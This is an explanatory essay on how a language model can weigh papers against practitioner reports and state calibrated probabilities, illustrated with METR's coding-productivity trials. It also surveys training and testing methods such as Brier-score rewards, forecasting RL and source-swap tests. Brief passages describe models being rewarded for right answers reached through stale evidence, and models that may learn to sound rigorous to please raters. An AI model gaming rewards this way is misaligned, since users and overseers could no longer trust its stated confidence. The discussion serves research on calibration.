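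Fixed wording for each level of certainty stops writers from making weak evidence sound strong, but the levels are not probabilities. *Interventions for quitting vaping* defines low certainty to mean that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. A reader can't learn from this definition whether the treatment is 55% or 80% likely to work. A model should give its best estimate of the probability and indicate how easily new evidence could change it. An estimate of 64% based on a few forum posts is much less stable than one based on a dozen recent tests.

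The answer should also give the date and kind of the main evidence, since a reader can't otherwise tell a current finding from an old one. In the database example, a model might write:

> An agent can probably do this, but I'd try it on a copy first. In the only careful test I found, agents failed most of the time, but it used systems from August 2025. Programmers have since reported that agents usually succeed, although many of these reports seem to draw on the same discussion. I think there's about a 65% chance that today's best agents usually manage this, and one good recent test could change that estimate a lot.

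This answer mentions the disagreement because it affects what the user should do. If the sources differed only over whether agents succeed 80% or 90% of the time, a user deciding whether to try one on a spare copy would not need to hear about it.

The model may also need to convert a general probability to the user's own case. The 64% is the chance that agents succeed at most such moves, but the user wants to know about one move. Suppose the success rate is 75% if agents usually succeed and 25% if they usually fail. The chance that this move works is then 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.57.

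When an error would do serious harm, the model should change its advice but not its estimate. Suppose a successful move would save three hours, while a failure on the live database would waste 30. With a 57% chance of success, the average result is 0.57 × 3 − 0.43 × 30, a loss of about 11 hours, and the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 91%. On a copy, where a failure might waste one hour, the average result is a gain of about 1.3 hours. Reporting 20% instead of 57% to sound careful would steer the user away from the live database, but it would also discourage a useful, low-risk test on the copy.

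## What should a model have said about AI coding tools in 2025 and 2026?

In July 2025 a randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. Later evidence suggests that the trial and its doubters were each partly right. Because the record is unusually full, we can say what a well-calibrated model should have answered in July 2025, February 2026 and December 2026, using only the evidence available at each date. Each time, the user asks whether AI tools will help an experienced developer finish work sooner on a large project they know well, and by how much.

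### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran with tools from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

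Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. They misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to observe because someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. This helps explain why they got even the direction of the effect wrong, which practitioners usually get right. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more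 of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort with AI, so they may have assumed it was also faster.

Soon after publication, one participant in the trial wrote that the models had become much more capable since February and that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The data from that participant's own tasks were consistent with anything from a 40% speed-up to a 200% slowdown, so they could not show whether AI sped up or slowed down even this one developer. Another participant, the only active maintainer of a large project, accepted that AI had slowed the work while making it feel faster. This developer expected future gains to come from running several agents at once, which the trial was not designed to measure.

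### July 2025: probably slower, for now

The trial was published within weeks of collecting its last data, but it was small, and earlier experiments had found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that 96 Google engineers finished a realistic task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. Another experiment had found a 56% time saving, but its task, writing a very basic web server, was little like most professional work.

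These results can all be right. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks the developers knew best, and they thought AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They explicitly did not conclude that AI slows developers in general.

Nobody had measured the effect of the newest models. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post from the same month, observed that the result rested on Claude 3.5 and that Claude 4 might be different, or might not. The participant's report was a reason to lean towards "different", but it came from someone whose group had just misjudged its own speed. A model should have answered roughly as follows:

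> If you know a large codebase well, AI tools will probably slow you down at the moment. I'd put the chance at about 70%. In the best trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but it had only 16 developers and the tools have improved since. On a new project or unfamiliar code, you're more likely to save time. You could time yourself to check, because the developers in the trial thought they were faster when they weren't.

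The 70% is a judgement. The trial made a slowdown considerably more likely than that for the developers and tools it tested, but the earlier experiments, the small sample and the newer models are all reasons to lower the figure.

By November, people were already using the trial to dismiss newer testimony. Anthropic had reported that heavy users among its staff estimated a median gain of 2x, and a forum user called wunan replied that they basically didn't believe it, because METR had shown that people overestimate such gains. The trial justified discounting the figure rather than ignoring it. The developers in the trial had overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported 2x to about 1.3x, which is still a gain.

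### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that developers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR still collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

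| Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Refusals bias the result because the missing people and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour unaided, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment includes 25 tasks with a 40% saving and 50 with none, so the measured saving falls to 13%, and it would fall to zero if the developer withheld all of the tasks that AI speeds up.

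METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran agents often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR (2026) concluded that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than in early 2025, but that the data were "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". METR was right to separate the two claims. If the two estimates for the original group were independent, a change as large as that from +19% to −18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Six of the 16 developers did not return, so even this comparison is imperfect, but it supports the direction of the change much better than its size.

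The developers' refusals to work without AI are also evidence, and stronger evidence than praise in a post, because refusing meant giving up pay. Developers in the first trial also believed that AI helped them, yet they agreed to do half their tasks without it, so the growing reluctance suggests that something had changed. It doesn't establish that the change was in speed. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and a person might take an Uber for comfort as well as to save time.

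Practitioners also reported a change. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the hype about coding agents exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was describing a phase shift. Like Stenberg's change of mind about AI-written security reports, his reversal deserves extra weight because he had been sceptical.

### February 2026: probably faster, by an unknown amount

> I'm about 85% confident that AI tools now save experienced developers time, even on projects they know well, but I can't tell you how much. A recent experiment points to a modest saving, but it left out many of the people and tasks that benefit most, so the real saving could be much larger. The well-known finding that AI makes developers 19% slower is about tools from early 2025.

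The answer changes direction because the evidence about newer tools, though poor, mostly suggests that they save time. If we start with no prior opinion and take the two follow-up estimates at face value, together they imply a nearly 90% chance that AI saved time. The missing tasks raise that figure, though the earlier slowdown is a reason to lower it a little.

A model could easily have been overconfident about the follow-up too. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That number came from ten developers, its margin of error included a slowdown, and METR itself considered the data unreliable. A model that judged claims by how often they appeared would have reported the boost as an established finding.

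In March, somebody writing as TFD tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the cases where AI had helped most. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and presented the result as a rough exploration, but it still shows that a plausible amount of selection could more than triple the estimate.

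### What 349 workers said about themselves

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Speed and value differ because people take on extra work when it takes less time. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI the researcher would never have built it. In a post on task substitution, METR (2026) describes a more general calculation in which Claude cuts the time for the tasks people give it by 80%, but total output rises by only about 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high.

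METR gave several reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported. The first trial had found a gap of about 40 percentage points between participants' estimates of the time saved and the measured result. METR's own staff, who knew about that gap, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, although they may have overcorrected or may do different work. Seven respondents answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could examine had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. That same month, METR (2026) again cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers when it gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

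The survey's respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because the people and the questions were different, but they suggest that respondents may have overestimated AI's value then and may be overestimating it now.

Correcting the survey's 3x for the error that METR measured in 2025 gives different results depending on the method. Dividing by 1.5 gives about 2x. Alternatively, 3x means that a task takes 33% of its former time, and adding the 39 percentage points by which developers misjudged their time gives 72%, or a speed of about 1.4x. Nobody knows which correction is better, or whether people misjudge agents in 2026 as they misjudged the tools of 2025. A model could use the survey as further support for a speed-up and as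 weak evidence that it is large, but not as a measurement of 3x.

### Measurements from the second half of 2026

A search found no randomised trial from the second half of 2026 that repeats METR's design with current tools. Instead, researchers have analysed company records, which avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI but make cause and effect harder to establish.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers between January and April. Engineers who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes, than a statistical model predicted they would have without them, with an uncertainty range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain did not clearly fade over the four months. Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, so the full effect of AI could be larger. However, the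 engineers chose whether to adopt agents, and those who did may have differed from their colleagues in ways the model missed. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools they studied.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms up to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. The pull request figure agrees well with Microsoft's, but AI may have inflated both by leading people to split the same work into more pull requests. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed tasks and projects, and their data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing the extra code took longer, and more of it needed revision.

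Other reports also show the gains shrinking between writing code and finishing a product. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises research that found smaller gains for projects and releases than for individual code changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software. Both may describe the same study, so a model should check before counting them as separate evidence.

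Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days included more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. The contributors are building an AI tool, so they are not typical users. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less.

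In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers with little experience of agents tried them on two days. The agent matched or beat working without AI on both days for only one task, which involved highly repetitive code that the engineers already understood well. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting. Practitioners also have trouble measuring productivity. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) writes that most people he talks to say AI makes development faster, but he adds that software has no objective measure of speed.

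A model searching for METR's latest work could also wrongly tell a user that METR now finds developers twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly the company's models are improving, not how quickly developers work. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that the models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

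### December 2026: faster, but less so for finished work

> Yes, I'm about 95% confident that AI tools now help most experienced developers write code faster. I'd guess that coding tasks take 20% to 50% less time, though nobody has measured this well for current tools. Your whole project will probably speed up less, because people still have to review the code. If you're new to agents or your work involves unusual hardware, the gain could be much smaller at first.

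The direction is more certain than in February because two large sets of company records now agree with the follow-up and the testimony. The lower end of the range comes from the Microsoft data. If engineers merge 24% more changes of the same size in the same hours, each change takes about 19% less time. The upper end comes from dividing the survey's 3x by 1.5, which gives 2x, or half the time. A model should keep the range wide because the lower end depends on how people divide up their work and the upper end depends on an untested correction.

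This answer also lags, because the Microsoft records end in April 2026 and those of the 718 firms end in March. The newest measurements of ordinary developers are therefore at least seven months old. A developer's report from last week could reasonably raise the estimate, especially if it includes times for similar tasks with and without the current tools.

### One case, chosen afterwards

The case is a single example, so it does not show how often testimony is more accurate than a trial. It was chosen because METR documented it unusually well and repeated its own work, and most disagreements between practitioners and papers have no such record. It may also make a compromise look wiser than it usually is. If the models had stopped improving in July 2025, the participant's warning would now look like an excuse for an unwelcome result.

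Hindsight may have affected the three answers, even though each uses only evidence from its own date. Someone who knows that the tools improved will find it easier to take the July warnings seriously. The later answers can't be scored yet, because nobody has established the true effect for February or December 2026. If a sound trial of the December tools found no saving for experienced developers, the 95% would have been a serious mistake.

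## How could a model be trained and tested to weigh sources well?

Developers could teach a model about sources in at least two ways. They could label each training text with its origin and let the model learn which origins tend to come with useful text. Or they could ask the model how likely claims are to be true and reward it according to how the claims turned out. Each method has worked to some extent in experiments, but none of those experiments taught a model when to believe a practitioner over a paper.

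### Learning from labels in the training text

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) showed that a language model can learn from its training text how reliable a source is. The researchers gave famous people made-up names such as "xyz". Some training texts stated who a name stood for, and others were questions and answers about that person, such as what xyz did for a living. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the other never did.

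The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, this time without questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new name better if the statement carried the tag that had proved reliable. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model must have learned in the first stage how much to trust each tag. The effect was small but consistent, and it was stronger in larger models.

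Some results are less encouraging, and all the data were artificial. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the questions and answers. In one test, it learned more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

A tag also counted as reliable if its statements agreed with the rest of the training text, whether or not they were true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could make the sources that support them look reliable. The first practitioner to report a change could then look unreliable, as with scores based on agreement between documents.

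On real web text, labels have made training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. Performance improved at all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. At 1.6 billion, the average score on ten tests rose from 55.7% to 56.7%, which matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

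When the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless code, the score was again 56.7%, so the original result does not show that the model had learned to rely more on Wikipedia than on a joke forum. Apparently, the model needed only labels showing which documents belonged together. It may then have learned from their contents which groups were more useful, or it may just have organised the text better without assessing any group's quality. Gao and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

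The addresses did affect how the trained model answered. On a test of common sense, it got 60.9% of questions right when a trivia website's address came before each question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. So the model had linked addresses to kinds of text, but it may have been imitating each site's style of answer rather than judging which site to believe.

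Labelling training data can also make a model worse. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and labelled half the training examples with the rules behind them. They gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model could complete it grammatically. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, while a model trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 25 symbols, they scored 82% and 83%, and models trained with less detailed labels reached 88%.

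Their explanation is that a model that often sees the label gets less practice at working it out from the text. If the same happens with sources, a model trained on text marked "paper" or "blog" could become worse at recognising expertise in a short quotation that a user pastes in without naming the source. Nobody has tested this, and grammar may be a poor analogy for reliability.

None of these three studies asked a model to choose between a paper and a blog that disagreed. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on text labeled with the kind of source, the author and the date of the systems described, and a second copy on the same text without labels. They would then ask both copies about past disputes whose outcomes are known. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that used dates as labels. For stale findings, a date would probably help more than a web address.

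### Learning from outcomes

Labels can teach a model which sources agree with other text, but only outcomes can teach it which sources were right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect dated claims, together with the papers, preprints, posts and threads that somebody could have read on that date.
2. Show the model only those sources and ask for the probability that the claim is true.
3. Wait for the outcome, or use a past claim whose outcome is known.
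4. Score the probability, and adjust the model so that reasoning that scored well becomes more likely.

Take the claim, dated 1 February 2026, that more than 10% of curl's security reports in April would turn out to be vulnerabilities. The sources available in February described a flood of slop and a valid share below 5%, so a model might have said 20%. The share reached about 16%, so the claim was true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

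Brier score = (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. One bad score means little, since a claim that deserves a 20% probability will still come true one time in five, but an average over hundreds of claims is informative.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to every finding in a collection of which half replicate, roughly the rate in the SCORE project. It scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on those that replicate and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on those that don't, for an average of 0.41. A model that says 50% each time scores 0.25. In general, if a share p of the claims is true and the model says q each time, then:

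average score = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the model's answer, and the first is zero only when q equals p. A model therefore does best by stating the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

A model can average below 0.25 on this collection only if it can tell which findings are more likely to replicate. If it sorts them into two halves, one where 80% replicate and one where 20% do, and gives those percentages as its probabilities, its average falls to 0.16. The score therefore rewards reading the sources closely as well as avoiding overconfidence.

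Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this score in reinforcement learning. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess pays as well as knowledge and the model has no reason to admit doubt. They used a different reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while the same answer with 10% confidence loses 0.01.

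The training questions required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers often removed one or both, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the usual one, while accuracy was nearly the same. On six other sets of questions, training with the usual reward widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward reduced it to 0.21, which is still a large error.

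Damani and colleagues also show that not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. The log score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so a model could get a higher reward by giving a clearly wrong answer with a confidence near zero than by giving its best answer. This problem does not arise when a model states only a probability. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes such training, using a log score and limiting probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

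Forecasting is closer to weighing sources, because the model has to judge the evidence before anyone knows the answer. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model ran its own searches but could see only pages from before a cut-off date. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 and clearly better than those of three other leading models.

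A model that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of them. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those that the betting market gave a 10% to 90% chance. But the market scored 0.189, so better forecasts were possible. Training had reduced the model's overconfidence without making its forecasts more useful than always answering 50%.

Training has done better against other models in finance, where a trained model with 30 billion parameters beat all the leading models it was compared with (*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, 2026). Both results are for whole forecasts, so they don't show whether the models learned anything about which kinds of source to trust.

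### Right answers from bad evidence

Training on outcomes can reward a model for a correct answer that it reached by poor reasoning. Afifi and colleagues published a transcript in which their trained model estimated, in June 2026, the chance that Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model drew on an article from August 2024 and reasoned as if the 2024 American election were still to come. Its estimate was 20%, no meeting took place, and it received a very good score of 0.04. A model that is often rewarded this way could learn that old sources are good enough.

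Copied sources cause the same problem. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the assistant cited several pages that all traced back to one origin. In another 32, it found conflicting evidence but didn't mention it. A reward based only on correctness would not have penalized any of these answers.

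Their remedy is a second reward for the use of evidence. A small model runs a series of checks and stops at the first failure. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two sources support it, whether those sources are independent, and whether the answer identifies any conflict. It then checks whether the answer states an agreement fairly or attributes each view to its source. If the sources conflict, the last check is whether the answer weighs their authority, dates and internal consistency.

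The researchers used this reward to train a model that wrote answers from a fixed set of pages. The share of answers that passed the first four checks rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, as graded by a separate, stronger model. After training, about a third of the answers still failed on independence. Zhao and colleagues measured only how the model used evidence, not whether its answers were true, so their reward should supplement outcomes rather than replace them.

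### If papers decide what was true

If training labels for practitioners' claims come from later papers, the model learns to defer to papers. Suppose practitioners make 100 claims about new tools, and 70 are correct. Papers later test every claim, but 40% of the papers use older tools, on which the claim fails. The papers then confirm only 42 claims, and a model trained on these results learns that practitioners are right 42% of the time instead of 70%.

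A trainer should settle as many claims as possible without relying on publications. The trainer can check on a test machine whether a setting corrupts files, and can check a maintainer's claim about incoming reports against the project's own records. If only a paper could settle a claim, the trainer should use one that tested the same version of the tool, and leave the claim unresolved if no such paper exists. Treating an unresolved claim as false would be like counting a reported drug reaction as a false alarm when nobody had followed it up.

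Testing every claim directly would cost too much, but testing a random sample would show how far off the papers' verdicts tend to be. This method works poorly for claims such as "AI makes experienced programmers faster". METR ran two large experiments on that question, and the second could not establish the size of the effect.

### Claims with outcomes are unusual

The claims that people eventually resolve differ from those users ask about. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that questions from betting sites are a biased selection. About 74% of Afifi and colleagues' training questions concerned politics, cryptocurrency or finance, and each had attracted at least $5,000 in bets. Nobody bets on whether a software library leaks memory, so a model trained on such questions could wrongly apply what it learned about news agencies and rumours to bug reports.

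Some researchers generate questions from news articles, which cover more subjects. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a set of 52,183 such questions. But journalists write about events that seem newsworthy, so this source would miss most of the small successes and failures that practitioners report.

A better method is to choose claims at random on the day people make them, before anyone can tell which will be resolved. Trainers can then give extra weight to the kinds of claim that are rarely resolved. If half of all claims about crashes are resolved but only 5% of claims about how easy code is to maintain, each resolved claim about maintenance should count ten times as much as one about crashes. This assumes that resolved and unresolved claims of the same kind are similar, and it can't test a model's confidence in claims that are never resolved.

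### Keeping later knowledge out

A model that already knows the outcome can score well without weighing any evidence. It may remember the outcome from training, or its search may return a page written or edited afterwards. The question can also reveal the outcome if its author wrote it with that outcome in mind.

Afifi and colleagues used three filters. The first blocked betting sites, the second removed pages and lines with dates after the cut-off, and the third used a language model to look for indirect hints. Filters like these can also remove legitimate evidence. In the Iran transcript, the third filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, which may be one reason the model relied on such old information.

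Leaving a gap in time is simpler. The stock-price researchers ended their training data in December 2023 and began testing in May 2025. The questions in *AlphaBet* use evidence from more than 30 days before each outcome. The strongest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tested a model that had finished training by 25 August 2026 on betting questions that opened on or after 31 August.

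That protection is practical for short-term forecasts but slow for research findings. The training questions written for *Belief-State* had answers within three to seven days, while a replication can take years. For older claims, trainers can ask the model the same question without sources. If it does much better than chance on claims from before its training cutoff and no better than chance on later ones, it probably learned the earlier outcomes in training, and the trainers should drop those earlier claims.

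### Sources change

A model can learn a source's record correctly and then apply it after the source has changed. Wallstreetbets' stock recommendations, for example, may have predicted returns before its membership grew sharply in 2021 but did not afterwards. Relying on resolved claims makes this error especially likely because those claims are always somewhat old.

One option is to give recent claims more weight when estimating a source's accuracy. Suppose a forum was right on 80 of 100 claims last year and on 10 of 25 in the past three months. The plain average is 90 out of 125, or 72%. If each of last year's claims counts a quarter as much as a recent one, the average is (20 + 10) / (25 + 25), or 60%. The recent claims alone give 40%, but with only 25 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

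Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest updating sources' trust scores using feedback, such as how long users stay on a page. Time on page would be a risky signal, because an entertaining falsehood can keep a reader there as long as an accurate report can. They also want the content itself to be checked, since a false label can raise a page's score.

Training the model on features of the text is more robust than training it on the source's name. A post that states the software version, the number of attempts and what failed is probably more credible than one that doesn't, regardless of how the forum has changed. These features can also become less useful once people learn to fake them, so trainers should report a model's score for each month instead of a single average.

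### Raters who reward polish

Companies also train models on human ratings of their answers. A rater with a few minutes can see that an answer has citations, percentages and a cautious tone, but often can't tell whether ten citations share one origin. A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound rigorous without weighing sources well. A search found no study that measures this effect, so its size is unknown. There is some reason to expect it, because language models gave considerable weight to impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's tests.

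Trainers could score the model's probabilities against outcomes instead of having raters judge them. Raters would then answer narrower questions that have a right answer, such as whether two pages rely on the same test. Trainers could also mix in pairs of answers in which the more polished one contains a known error, and give less weight to raters who prefer it. The same check would work for the language models that often replace human raters.

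### Tests that separate judgement from habit

A model can do well on average through a habit that happens to suit the test, such as always believing papers in a collection where papers are right more often than posts. To detect this, researchers can change one feature of the evidence and see whether the answer changes as it should.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
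| Swap the source | Exchange the labels and keep the text | Moves its probability slightly, in the right direction |
| Change the date | Make the tested systems older or newer | Trusts an old result less as evidence about the present |
| Copy a report | Show one report once, then ten times | Gives the same answer both times |
| Plant a false claim | Compare it with a true claim in the same style | Accepts the true claim far more often |
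| Split by source | Group past claims by their main source | Is equally well calibrated in every group |

In the earlier example about moving database records, treating the paper as a preprint lowered the final answer only from 36% to 34%, so that swap should barely change a good model's answer.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested fact-checking models by swapping the high and low reliability labels on pieces of evidence without changing the text. In all but one of 50 comparisons, the models became less confident when the swap lowered trust and more confident when it raised trust, as they should. But the swap also changed the verdict in 4% to 23% of the cases where the Qwen3 models were confident. In one case, raising the label on a Facebook page from low to high changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted",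 both with 95% confidence.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts made the larger model worse, raising its rate of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%. Su and colleagues note that every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could judge those claims correctly from the label alone. A model could learn the same shortcut from a training set in which most claims from blogs were false.

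They then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. This lowered the rate from 8.9% to 7.8% in the smaller model and had no detectable effect in the larger one. Stating the rule in the prompt raised the smaller model's rate to 20.0%, mostly because the model declined to give a verdict more often.

Their rule, that a label should never change the verdict, is too strict for a model that states probabilities. If the text alone makes a claim 52% likely, a less reliable source could fairly lower that to 45%, which reverses the verdict. A better measure would compare the size of the shift with how much the two kinds of source differ in accuracy. Existing measures of source preference can't provide that comparison. *Whose Facts Win?* used invented entities, so neither answer was correct.

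The date test should vary the age of the systems a paper tested, not its publication date. In the database example, the paper alone gave a 66% chance that agents still fail, because its systems were 16 months old. The same formula gives 88% for systems one month old and 53% for systems four years old. Changing only the publication date should barely change a good model's answer. As a control, the test should include theorems and statements about the past, such as what GPT-4o scored in September 2024, because age should make no difference to them.

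In the copying test, one post should lower the model's estimate of the chance that agents usually fail from 66% to 49%, and nine copies of that post should leave the estimate at 49%. The test also needs ten reports of separate trials, which should lower the estimate much further. Without that comparison, a model could pass by ignoring all agreement between reports. The retraining described earlier, which made a model less sensitive to repeated text, also made it less responsive to a second user who agreed.

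For the planted claim, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing true updates with plausible false ones. A model that rejects every surprising claim will resist the false updates but also miss the true ones. Researchers should therefore report how often the model accepts each kind. If it accepts 80% of the true updates and 75% of the false ones, it is easy to persuade and poor at telling them apart.

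The two kinds of update must differ in a way that a careful reader could notice, such as an impossible number or a second source that independently checked the claim. Without such a clue, the right response to both is to stay unsure. Researchers can also attribute a false claim to a famous source. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a test prompt that attributes misinformation to the journal *Nature*. Researchers should plant claims in a closed set of documents, because a false page on the open web could mislead other people.

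Comparing calibration by source type can reveal errors that an overall score hides. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 200 claims, and 140 turn out to be true, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But suppose also that half the claims came mainly from papers and half mainly from posts, and that 55 of the 100 from papers were true, compared with 85 of the 100 from posts. The model's probabilities were then too high for claims from papers and too low for claims from posts. With 100 claims in a group, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, so finding a 5-point bias would take around 400 claims of each type.

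Researchers should keep some of these tests out of training. Su and colleagues added a reward for giving the same verdict before and after a swap. The reward further reduced changed verdicts on the swap used in training, but the model did worse on a milder change of labels than one trained without it.

### ConflictScore

Another test measures whether an answer acknowledges that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, use a language model to split an answer into single claims and label each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One version of the score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and another contradicts. If four of six claims are in that position, the score is 0.67. The other version averages the share of contradicting documents:

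share = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both. A claim that includes the exception, such as "most people should get the vaccine, but not those with certain allergies", counts as supported by documents on either side, so adding the necessary qualification can improve an answer's score.

The labelling correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the test's own answers, some of which were out of date.

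Telling models to be balanced helped little. On 100 reports, GPT-5.4 Mini's score on the first version fell from 0.51 to 0.50. Showing a model the conflicts in its own answer worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, instructions alone raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8%, while having it revise its answers after seeing their conflicts raised it to 89.0%.

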